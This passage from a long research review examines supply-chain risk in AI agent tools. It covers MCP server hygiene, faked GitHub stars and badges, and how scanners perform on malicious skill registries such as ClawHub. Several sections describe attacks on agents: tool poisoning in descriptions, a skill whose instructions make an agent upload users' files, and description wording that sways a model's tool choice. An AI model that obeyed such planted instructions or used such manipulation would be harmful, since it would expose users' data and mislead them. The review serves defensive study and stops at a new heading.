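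Faulting hygiene tools for this would be unfair, because their developers built them to detect neglect and risks in the software supply chain (the people, systems and outside code that a package depends on). Those risks are substantial. Zahan and Williams cite industry figures in which the average time to fix vulnerable dependencies rose from under 25 days in 2017 to more than 400 in 2024. The same source counted over 700,000 malicious packages between 2019 and 2024.

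The studies may underestimate the value of some checks. Branch-Protection and Dangerous-Workflow are meant to make it harder for an outsider to insert code into a project, but neither study measured how often outsiders did this. A project whose practices prevented such an attack could still have as many known vulnerabilities as a similar project without those practices.

### Neglect among MCP servers

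The npm results are relevant to many agent tools because developers write a large share of MCP servers in JavaScript, the language npm serves, but the studies did not examine MCP servers separately. Research on MCP servers has used simpler hygiene signals to estimate how many listed projects are worth considering.

For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected listings from six MCP marketplaces between July and September 2025. After merging duplicates, they had 17,313 entries (16,950 servers and 363 clients). They kept 8,401 of these (8,060 servers and 341 clients) and classed the rest, just over half, as invalid or low-value.

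An automatic filter made most of these decisions. It looked for:

- placeholder repositories with only an initial commit and an empty README
- forks (copies of another project) with no changes of their own
- projects whose last commit was more than 12 months old
- templates that nobody had developed into a working project
- repositories with fewer than five source files or no documentation, which it marked for review

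The share of servers that passed varied widely between marketplaces. It was 26% for MCP Market, 43% for MCP.so (the largest of the six) and 75% for Cursor Directory (one of the smallest). The number of servers a marketplace advertises is therefore a poor guide to how many usable ones it offers.

Guo and colleagues checked 500 entries by hand and found that the filter was 93.5% accurate at detecting invalid servers. They did not report precision and recall separately, so we don't know how often the filter rejected a usable server or how often it kept an invalid one.

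The filter also seems to have missed many inactive projects. Of the 8,060 servers that passed, 40.9% had changed within the previous 90 days, but 21.9% (roughly 1,770) had not changed for more than a year. The 12-month rule should have excluded them, which would have lowered the share of the original servers that passed to about 37%.

Some of the rejected servers may still be small, finished tools that work. Guo and colleagues use "low-value" to describe the state of a project, which they judged from repositories and marketplace listings. They did not send requests to the servers to find out whether they worked.

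Someone choosing tools for an agent can still save time with the same rules. Empty placeholders and undeveloped templates have no useful functions, so auditing them is unnecessary. An unchanged fork adds nothing to the original project, and the original is more likely to receive fixes, so it makes more sense to evaluate the original.

A year without changes to a project may not matter if the tool relies on a fixed formula, such as a converter from metres to feet. It is more worrying if the server connects to an online service, which may have changed, or if its dependencies have since had security fixes. Before using such a server, an operator could scan its dependencies for known vulnerabilities and decide who will repair the code if the original developer doesn't respond. If nobody can, it is safer to choose another server.

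## How easily can badges, stars and scores be gamed?

Developers usually know more about the quality of their tools than the people who might install them. According to signalling theory, people in this situation rely on signals, which are visible facts that indicate a quality they can't easily observe. The standard example is a job applicant's degree. An employer can check it in minutes, but might need months to judge the ability it indicates.

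Assessment signals are more reliable than conventional signals because they are hard to produce without the quality they stand for. For example, a project can't easily show that its tests run 95% of its code unless somebody has written many tests. A conventional signal is easy to display and has meaning only by custom. Any developer can add a "PRs welcome" badge, which invites outsiders to propose changes (pull requests), without intending to read the proposals.

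### What badges reveal about npm packages

*Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) examined 294,941 npm packages and found that 46% had at least one badge. The most common badges showed whether the project's automated build had passed or which version was the latest. The researchers classed a badge as an assessment signal if it reported the result of an analysis, such as test coverage or a check for outdated dependencies, and as a conventional signal if it repeated public information, such as a download count, or made an unchecked statement.

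They also surveyed developers, and 88% of the 32 maintainers who replied agreed that badges in general indicate a project's quality. Of the 57 contributors who replied, 53% agreed, and 61% said badges did not influence their decision to contribute to a package. Only about 15% of those invited replied, so these percentages are rough.

The assessment badges were mostly associated with the qualities developers expected. Packages with build or coverage badges had larger test suites, and outside contributors to those packages were more likely to include tests with their proposed changes. Packages with a badge from a dependency-management service had 27% higher odds of having only up-to-date dependencies. For example, if 37% of packages without the badge were fully up to date, about 43% of similar packages with it would be.

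But the badges added little to what an outsider could already see. A statistical model that used facts such as the time since the last update and the number of dependencies, contributors and stars explained 17.3% of the deviance, a measure of how much packages varied in whether they were fully up to date. Adding badges raised this to 17.4%.

The badge may not have caused the improvement either, since developers may add badges while tidying up a project. Trockman and colleagues followed 1,761 packages from nine months before they adopted a badge to nine months after. The packages' dependencies became about 2.5 times fresher around the time a badge of any kind appeared, then slowly fell behind again. The decline was about 80% slower for packages with a dependency-management badge. Even packages whose badges showed plain information, such as a version number, had higher odds of being up to date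 (17% higher according to the paper's text, although its regression coefficient implies 12%).

The study ignored the values on the badges, so a project displaying 20% coverage counted the same as one displaying 95%. It also measured test suites by their size, not by whether the tests were correct.

### How hard each metric is to fake

In *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025) considered how hard it would be for a project's own maintainer to fake the data behind common metrics. They broke down four metrics, including OpenSSF's criticality score and npm's scores for quality, popularity and maintenance, into seven kinds of data.

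| Data | What people infer from it | Effort to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history | The project is active | Low |
| Issue tracker (users' reports and requests) | The developers respond to users | Low |
| Downloads | Many people use the package | Low |
| Repository contents, such as a licence | The developers follow good practice | Low, but the changes are usually genuine |
| Dependent packages | Other software relies on the package | Low to medium |
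| Stars, forks and contributors | Many people value the project | Medium |
| Media presence | The project is widely known | High, partly because nobody has defined how to measure it |

Maintainers control much of this data. GitHub, for example, displays the commit dates they supply without checking them. Stars are harder to fake because each account can give a project only one, but they can be bought. Swierzy and colleagues cite prices of €0.08 per star for those that GitHub tends to remove within a month and €0.80 for those from more convincing accounts. At those prices, the 1,000 stars needed for full popularity marks in Archestra's quality score would cost between €80 and €800.

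Scores can be distorted unintentionally. The React project, for instance, automatically closes issues that have been inactive for a long time, which improves the figures behind npm's maintenance score even if nobody has fixed the reported problem.

Money gives people a reason to distort the figures. In early 2024, a project called tea introduced a scheme to reward open-source developers according to how much other software depended on their packages. Swierzy and colleagues looked at the highest-ranked projects on tea's test network and found that npm had removed or replaced most of them. Where records survived, the projects had thousands of dependent packages but fewer than 10 downloads a week.

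The researchers then searched npm for similar spam. They flagged recent packages with few versions and at least one other warning sign, such as dependencies that had nearly all appeared within the same four weeks. They also flagged everything that depended on those packages. They found 71,710 suspected spam packages, 2% of all public packages on npm. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found only spam, which gave them 95% confidence that no more than 3% of the full set was legitimate.

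Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were in the spam set. When the ranking also counted indirect dependents, none of the top 1,000 were, presumably because little genuine software relied on the spam. Researchers have often used lists of the packages with the most dependents as samples of trustworthy software, for example to test malware detectors, but a list based on direct dependents would now be more than half spam.

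### Fake stars and malware

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for stars that project owners had bought, exchanged or rewarded with gifts. Their program, StarScout, analysed 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 and looked for two patterns:

- accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else
- groups of at least 50 accounts that starred at least 10 of the same repositories, with each repository receiving at least 25 of the group's stars within 30 days

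StarScout found about 6 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories. Fake accounts also star popular projects to look genuine, so a suspected fake star does not prove that the project's owner paid for it. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that received more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month, making up over half of that month's stars and over 10% of the all-time total. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

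Outsiders can't confirm that a particular star is fake, so He and colleagues tested the program indirectly. It found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. These differences suggest that most of the detections were right, but they don't show exactly what share.

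Fake starring grew sharply in 2024. Suspected fake stars never made up more than about 1% of the stars given in a month, but they were concentrated in relatively few projects. In July 2024, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

Most of the campaigns probably promoted malware. The deleted repositories often had names advertising pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. Their contents were gone, so He and colleagues inferred their purpose from the names and from similar repositories that were still online. One of these had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were suspected fakes. It looked like a blockchain application but contained code that stole cryptocurrency. In a random sample of 299 surviving repositories, 31% were spam or phishing.

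AI projects were the largest category after spam and phishing. They made up 17% of the surviving repositories that the researchers classified, and 32% of those that had reached GitHub's list of trending projects. However, the researchers could link only 229 of the 18,617 repositories to packages in a registry such as npm or PyPI, and most of those packages had no known dependents. Counting registry packages would miss skills and MCP servers that people install straight from GitHub, and the data end shortly after Anthropic introduced MCP.

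### False data, honest work and overreading

Buying stars for `convert_currency`, the invented tool with the faulty division, would falsify its star count, which would no longer reflect how many people had chosen to star the project. GitHub could respond by finding the accounts involved and removing their stars.

Swierzy and colleagues don't count changes such as adding a licence file as spoofing, because they don't misrepresent anything. Suppose the tool had no licence and scored 0 on Scorecard's License check. With the same five checks as in the earlier example, its total would be 225 / 32.5 = 6.9. Adding a standard licence in the right folder would raise this to 250 / 32.5 = 7.7 and give users clear permission to use and change the code.

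Fraud detection can't help here because there is no fraud. The developers may still have added the licence only to improve their score, and `convert_currency` would still return 80 USD instead of 125.

Work aimed at a score can still be useful. Contributors may write tests to keep the percentage on a coverage badge from falling, and those tests can benefit the package, depending on what they check. Several maintainers surveyed by Trockman and colleagues expected their badges to encourage contributors to write tests for this reason.

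An accurate badge can also mislead people who read too much into it. If the tests for `convert_currency` expect the wrong answer, a "build passing" badge is still true, but a user who takes it to mean that the tool converts correctly is mistaken. A more specific label, with a link to the tests, would make this mistake less likely.

### Do inflated numbers attract users?

Fake popularity does the most harm if it changes what people install. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) tested whether it does with two field experiments on Python packages in 2023.

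In the first experiment, the researchers identified 622 newly listed packages with public GitHub repositories and randomly chose 100 to receive extra stars. People in the researchers' network starred all 100, and the researchers bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of them. The median number of stars rose by 20 for the 75 packages without bought stars and by 69 for the 25 with them. The researchers tracked downloads until October and found no significant difference between either group and the packages given no extra stars. They also detected no effect on code contributions or other activity.

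The second experiment covered 23,965 packages. A script downloaded each of 4,823 randomly chosen packages 100 times, which raised their median download count from about 20 to about 100. The gap between these packages and the others stayed between 72 and 75 downloads for four months. It would have kept growing if the higher count had attracted users.

This is strong evidence against a lasting effect for a typical package. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap ran from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more downloads a day, or at most about 15 extra downloads over the next 145 days. The average change is much less certain because a few very popular packages dominate it, and its confidence interval extended to 4,211 extra downloads a day.

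An earlier draft, Shen and Sood's (2026) *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, reported that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average increase of about 86,000 downloads, or 83% of the average package's total, so it could easily have missed a smaller increase. The star experiment had only 25 packages in its high-dose group and could also have missed a moderate effect.

He et al. found a small, temporary benefit from fake stars, but they measured later stars instead of downloads. A 1% increase in fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the relationship with fake stars turned slightly negative. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the projects may explain these results.

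Shen and colleagues suggest that developers paid little attention to the numbers because a bad package can break their software, so they have a strong reason to check its quality. They warn that this protection may be largely absent in agentic coding, where a language model chooses and installs packages with little human oversight. They also caution that real campaigns can be larger and last longer than their own.

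The experiments also left out rankings, because the researchers deliberately added too few stars to put a project on GitHub's trending page. A high rank can matter even to people who ignore the count, since it determines which options they see first. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that security researcher O'Reilly had inflated the download count of a demonstration skill to more than 4,000. The skill, which contained a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer), became the most downloaded on the ClawHub registry. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw in how ClawHub handles downloads that could also take a skill to first place. Silverfort sells security products, but O'Reilly's demonstration supports its concern.

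### What influences an agent's choice

There is little direct evidence on whether agents follow stars or badges. Shen and colleagues proposed giving coding agents a choice of packages with randomly varied star and download counts, but the closest available studies test something else.

An agent choosing among tools that are already connected usually can't see badges, stars or scores, because it sees only the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas. Popularity could matter earlier, when a person or an agent searches a registry for something to install. It could also influence the model if a tool's description mentions it.

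Faghih and colleagues, who showed that wording can strongly affect a model's choice of tool, also tested claims about popularity and maintenance. They gave models pairs of identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description. When that sentence claimed over 10,000 GitHub stars, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 57% of cases and the original in 51%, sometimes using both. Claims of 1,000 or 100,000 stars had similarly small effects, and none of the three claims made much difference to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

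A claim that the tool was "actively maintained" had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 80% of cases and the original in 19%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 48% and 27%. The models had no evidence that any of these claims were true. Both models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

Popularity could also influence an agent through the order in which tools are listed. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two tools with identical descriptions, it used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that newer models also often picked the first tool when only the names differed. If a host or registry listed the most popular tools first, a faked download count could affect the agent's choice even if the model never saw it.

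Online shopping provides stronger evidence that badges sway agents. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their results imply that doubling the number of reviews would raise a 10% chance to between 13% and 16%. The badge still had a large effect when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page.

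This is only an analogy for software, because the shopping agents had to choose from a single page of results, whereas a coding agent may be able to read a package's code or run its tests. The user's instructions also matter, since the badge had less influence when Allouah and colleagues told the agents to prioritise price.

An agent may also pick software from memory without checking current metrics. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested ten models on programming tasks that required them to name library versions. With one style of prompt, 37% to 56% of tasks included a version with at least one known vulnerability. The same small set of vulnerable versions appeared across all ten models, which the study attributes to a shared bias from training. The study covers the choice of versions, not the choice between competing packages, but it suggests that removing fake stars today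 might not change what a model recommends.

### Making the signals harder to fake

Swierzy and colleagues recommend examining how a metric has changed over time, because a believable history takes the most effort to fake. A sudden jump in stars deserves a closer look, although genuine publicity can also cause one. The registry needs to record the history itself, since maintainers can supply false commit dates. It also needs to save star counts regularly, as Shen and colleagues did every day, because GitHub's data interface keeps no record of stars that have since been removed. This method is of little use for judging a new tool, which has little history to examine.

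Comparing metrics can expose a campaign that inflates only some of them. The tea projects looked suspicious because they had thousands of dependent packages but fewer than 10 weekly downloads, though the number of dependents would have looked good on its own. Swierzy and colleagues also suggest starting from a set of projects known to be genuine and checking whether any of them depend on the package. Comparisons are harder when catalogues publish different figures. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of agent skills, had to analyse two marketplaces separately because skillsmp reports stars and ClawHub reports downloads.

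Another option, proposed by He et al., is to give more weight to stars from established users or from developers who use the software, and to quietly ignore stars from suspicious accounts. This would make cheap accounts less useful, but it would not stop more careful fakers. About 15% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns had a realistic mix of activity, including code changes and new repositories. Stars from honest newcomers would also count for less.

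Faghih and colleagues suggest giving agents a reputation for each tool, based on how it has behaved in earlier use. Other agents would supply the reports, and a trusted third party would combine them. This would be closer to what users want to know than a star count. But someone who can create thousands of fake packages might also create fake agents, so the third party would need to check who sent each report.

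Shen and colleagues recommend displaying security scores such as Scorecard more prominently because they consider these scores harder to fake than popularity. That is doubtful if the maintainer is trying to mislead, because the maintainer controls the licence files, security policies and commit histories. Swierzy and colleagues rate these as easier to change than stars.

Swierzy and colleagues consider manual assessment the most resilient method, because it is difficult to fake a complete and consistent picture of a project. A registry can't review every listing this way, but it can check a random sample. If reviewers examine 100 highly rated tools and find no fakes, the registry can be 95% confident that fakes make up no more than about 3% of that group. The reviewers could also call each tool with a few inputs whose correct answers they know, which would expose errors that checks on stars,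 downloads or accounts can't.

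## What do security scanners find in agent tools, and do they agree?

Stars, licences and commit dates describe a package's popularity and upkeep. Security scanners inspect its contents, including the code, the instructions and any bundled files. They look for vulnerabilities, which are unintended flaws that an attacker could exploit, and malware, which is code or text written to cause harm. Many scanners report both, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that a tool is malicious.

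### How the scanners work

The simplest method compares a package's files with a list of rules, each describing a risky pattern. For each match, the scanner reports the rule, the location and the severity. It may then apply a threshold, for example by failing any package with a high-severity match. Pattern rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they can't show why the code does something. For example, a backup tool and a data-stealing tool may both read files and send them over the network.

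Another method compares files with known malware. The scanner computes a fingerprint of each file and searches for signatures, which are sequences of bytes seen in earlier attacks. Reputation services also check web addresses against lists of harmful sites. VirusTotal, a Google service, combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. This method raises few false alarms, but it works best on malware that someone has already identified.

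A newer kind of scanner gives a language model the tool's instructions, usually with its scripts, and a list of risks to look for. The model works out what the tool would make an agent do and compares that with the tool's stated purpose. It returns a list of concerns, which the scanner turns into a score or verdict.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation-editing skill that shows why it helps to read both the instructions and the script. The instructions tell the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script uploads the file to an outside server. Backups are routine and many legitimate scripts upload files, so only reading the two together reveals that the skill sends users' documents to a stranger. A language model can make this connection, but its verdict may change if the developers switch models.

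Some products combine these methods. Skill scanners from Cisco and Sentry, for example, can use pattern rules alone or together with a language model.

### What scans have found

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), who later graded tool descriptions, carried out an early large scan of MCP servers. Their paper, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source servers, 343 from the official MCP collection and 1,556 from other GitHub repositories.

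The servers did well by common measures of project health. They averaged 5.5 commits a week, compared with 2.5 for traditional open-source software, and 42.2% used automated build and test systems, compared with 40.3%. The median number of contributors was two in both groups. The servers' developers took longer to resolve issues, with a median of 5.6 days compared with 4.0.

SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker, found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers. The most common was an exposed password or key, found in 3.6%. A specialised scanner, mcp-scan, found tool poisoning (harmful instructions in a tool's description) in 5.5% of the servers it checked. These figures cover the whole group, so they don't show whether the healthier servers had fewer vulnerabilities.

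SonarQube also found serious signs of poor design in 66% of the servers, most often overly complex code, and serious bugs in 14.4%. It finds bugs by matching known patterns of faulty code, so it would probably miss the wrong division in `convert_currency`.

Skills have also attracted deliberate attacks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub, the skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The skills stole passwords, keys for AI services and data from cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. To publish a skill, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

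The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, at about the same time. In a technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found that 534 (13.4%) had at least one critical issue, and they confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. They didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. In a later snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills, Zhao and colleagues picked out 2,473 candidates and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the total. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of these, so the number of malicious skills can fall sharply when a registry removes one account.

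### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub scans its skills with VirusTotal, with a static analyser that uses pattern rules, and with SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that uses a language model. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May 2026. On ClawHub, SkillSpector mainly assessed the instructions, declared capabilities and other descriptive data, so it didn't see everything in the bundled code.

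Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged.

Much of the disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags far more skills than the other two scanners. It flagged 48.7% of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%, so all three could have flagged at most 6.6% in common. SkillSpector alone accounted for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills with a single flag. But the other two scanners also disagreed, despite flagging similar numbers of skills: the static analyser flagged only 11% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged. If the three scanners had flagged skills independently, about 167 skills would have received all three flags by chance. The actual number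 was 468, which shows some agreement, but not much.

After the scans, an automated reviewer called ClawScan gives each skill a final verdict based on the three results, the skill's origin and any earlier moderation. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each group.

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analyser | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
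| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. It was nearly five times as likely to flag a clean skill as a malicious one. Koc and colleagues explain that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal checks the bundled files, where malware is often found. SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent broad powers or don't fully disclose what a skill does.

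A SkillSpector flag is therefore a warning about risk and doesn't imply wrongdoing. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, because it uses the login from the user's desktop app. ClawScan rated it clean because it does this openly and for its stated purpose. A remote control for Roku television devices, however, was rated suspicious even though its publisher is a known OpenClaw maintainer. The tool could also accept commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its documentation didn't properly disclose.

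No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206 skills classified as malicious. Their classification was based on the skill's origin or moderation history. Some of the 206 may not be malware in the usual sense. One openly helped users get around websites' bot protections, which the registry did not allow.

### What the ClawHub labels can support

A language model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of the final verdicts. No person confirmed them for this dataset, so "malicious" in the table means the model gave that verdict. The verdicts are also not independent of the scanners, because ClawScan receives their results before it produces a verdict. SkillSpector's high rate among suspicious skills may partly reflect two language models using similar criteria for risk, or one model's output influencing the other's.

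Koc and colleagues also have a stake in the subject. Koc and one co-author work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind the registry, and the other four work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They write that the disagreement does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners and recommend using several kinds together. The small overlap supports using more than one scanner, but it doesn't show that each one works well. SkillSpector may have missed 192 malicious skills because the evidence was in files it didn't assess, because it overlooked evidence in the instructions, or because some verdicts were wrong. People would have to review the skills to find out, and Koc and colleagues plan to include human labels in a later version.

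The figures on disagreement are more reliable, because counting how often two scanners flag the same skill doesn't require knowing which one is right.

### Checking alarms against the repository

An independent study, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), found a similar lack of agreement among scanners on another marketplace. It compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one. All five scanners flagged 33 skills, or 0.12% of the 27,111.

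The same study shows that the rates can be unstable. In March 2026, 36% of the ClawHub skills that VirusTotal had checked were classed as suspicious. In the May snapshot that Koc and colleagues used, the figure was 8%. The registry had grown about fourfold in between, and the two teams may have counted some results differently.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms were false because the scanners looked at each skill in isolation. A skill that runs commands on a server may seem dangerous, but less so if it belongs to a well-documented server-management project. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had rated high-risk and examined 2,887 pairings of a skill with its GitHub repository.

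A language model read parts of the skill, the README and up to three other files from the repository. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the repository looked malicious. The researchers combined these judgments with a score for the repository's age, size, activity and popularity. About 72% of the skills fitted their project's subject at least moderately well. Only 15 pairings (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

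This is good evidence that many alarms concern ordinary development work, but it doesn't show that 99.5% of them were false. A harmful skill could belong to a project that looks honest, and the age, activity and popularity scores use kinds of data that project owners can fake. Two researchers manually reviewed 18 of the repositories and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the repositories could still be harmful. The analysis also excluded ClawHub, the site of the largest known campaigns, because its skills had no GitHub repository to compare them with.

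### How often is an alarm right?

Measuring precision and recall requires skills already known to be malicious or benign. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from the wild, 27 came from the test files of existing scanners, and a language model generated the other 3,214. The researchers kept a generated skill only if it passed a test in an isolated environment, where they recorded its effects on files, programs and the network. Attacks made only of text leave no such traces, so a second language model judged the agent's response to them.

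They tested nine tools in twelve configurations. The table shows six of these, and its final column recalculates precision for a registry where 1% of skills are malicious.

| Scanner | Recall | False alarms (of 4,000) | Precision on the benchmark | Precision if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 937 | 80.5% | 4% |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 71.4% | 2% |
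| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 | 84.6% | 5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 | 78.5% | 4% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 93.2% | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 99.5% | 69% |

The last two columns differ because about half the skills in the benchmark are malicious, which is far more than in a real registry. Snyk Agent Scan wrongly flagged 82 of 4,000 benign skills, or 2.05%. In a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, it would correctly flag about 29 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 203 of the other 9,900:

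29 / (29 + 203) = 12%

About seven in eight of the scanner's alarms would be false, even though it would be working as well as it did on the benchmark. Sentry's scanner would find 98 of the 100 malicious skills but also flag about 2,300 benign ones, so someone would have to review roughly 24 alarms for each malicious skill found.

The 1% is an illustration, but it is close to the 0.95% that Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub. The real share could be higher because they examined only the skills their scanner flagged.

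The benchmark's choice of skills also affects these estimates. The benign skills were among ClawHub's most downloaded, and all had passed its security screening, which uses VirusTotal. The test would therefore omit any benign skills rejected because of a VirusTotal alarm, so VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags benign skills. The generated skills cover many kinds of attack in similar numbers, whereas real attackers favour a few. Of the 703 wild skills, 86.6% tried to install malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them.

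On the wild skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%. With 77.2% recall, about 28% of Snyk's alarms would be correct in the 1% example. VirusTotal found 99.3% of the wild skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole passwords or keys. Its high recall on wild skills reflects the methods attackers were using and could fall quickly if those methods changed.

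Snyk's own figures are much better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that their detectors for critical problems found 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. But they had found those malicious skills by reviewing what their scanner flagged, so the test left out any that it had missed entirely, and recall was bound to look high. They caution that the result holds only for their test set. Snyk also describes its scanner as using several language models, while Guo and colleagues list Snyk Agent Scan as a rule-based tool, so the two teams may have tested different configurations.

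### The best detectors of late 2026

Newer detectors are designed to reduce false alarms while keeping recall high. Zhao and colleagues use a language model only to translate a skill's instructions into simple program steps, such as "read file" and "send data". Their program links these steps to the bundled code and applies fixed rules to trace where sensitive data goes. On 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, it averaged 95.2% recall and 80.2% precision across five language models. This implies it flagged about 24% of the benign skills, so in the 1% example only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

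*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds evidence from running each skill. An AI agent tries out the skill in an isolated environment, skips harmful actions and records what the skill asked for. Other language models then weigh this record alongside the skill's text and the results of a static scan. The system found 68 of 80 malicious skills (85%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones (8%). Cisco's scanner with a small language model also found 68 but wrongly flagged 40 of the benign skills.

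The researchers also tested what each type of evidence contributed. With only the skill's text, the system found 68% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. Adding the static scan cut the false alarms to 3, but the system then found only 35% of the malicious skills. Adding the record of the test run in place of the scan raised detection to 79%, with 5 false alarms. Observing a skill run therefore helped much more than applying extra rules to its files. But if 1% of skills were malicious, only about 9% of the alarms from the version using the test run would be correct. That estimate is rough because 60 benign skills are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely.

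In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SCAN-MCP, their program for finding vulnerabilities in MCP servers, with other scanners on the same 100 servers. They tried to reproduce every reported flaw in an isolated environment and confirmed 124 of 150 reports (83%) from SCAN-MCP, 70 of 191 (37%) from AI-Infra-Guard, and 27 of 141 (19%) from Semgrep, which uses pattern rules. A Cisco scanner that checked whether each tool's code matched its description made only two reports, both wrong.

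SCAN-MCP also looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence, and 19 of its confirmed reports involved such flaws. But AI-Infra-Guard found 43 real flaws in individual tools that SCAN-MCP missed. The total number of flaws in the 100 servers is unknown, so SCAN-MCP's high precision doesn't show how many it missed.

The developers of all three systems ran these tests themselves, and the results for Cisco's skill scanner varied widely between tests. Without a language model, the scanner found 91% of the malicious skills in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, with a false alarm rate of 55%, and 36% in MalSkillBench, with a false alarm rate of 10%. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, one of the scanner's local configurations found 2.5%, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The tests used different skills and settings, and Truong-Le and colleagues treated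 even a single alert as a malicious verdict, so a recall figure is of little use without its settings and test set.

### What a clean result means

A clean result means only that one scanner, with its current rules and settings, found none of what it looks for, and another scanner may still detect problems. *MalSkills* (2026), which used another new detector, reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already scanned their listings. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports 131 manually confirmed malicious skills on three marketplaces. Of these, 82 posed as harmless, and most of the 82 got past the existing scanners tested, including SkillSpector and Cisco's. Malware authors also adapt to known scanners, so a detector's past results may overstate how well it will detect new attacks.

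Running several scanners helps, but someone still has to decide how to combine their results. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any of its three scanners flagged, it would have blocked 156 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, along with 15,273 clean ones. If it had required all three scanners to agree, it would have blocked at most 14 of the malicious skills, because SkillSpector flagged no more than that. A registry could instead block a skill when a signature scanner identifies known malware and send warnings about broad powers or poor disclosure to a reviewer.

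A user who sees a "no issues found" label should check which scanner produced it, when, and which files it examined. If a scanner flags a behaviour, the user should first check whether the tool needs it to do its job. For example, a backup tool needs to read files, which a currency converter has no reason to do.

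## Does the tool do what its description says?

A user has to know what a tool is for to judge whether it needs to read files or contact a server. Most users learn this from the tool's description, which the model also uses to determine when to call the tool. Shi and colleagues tested how often the descriptions of published MCP tools match their code.

### What counts as a mismatch

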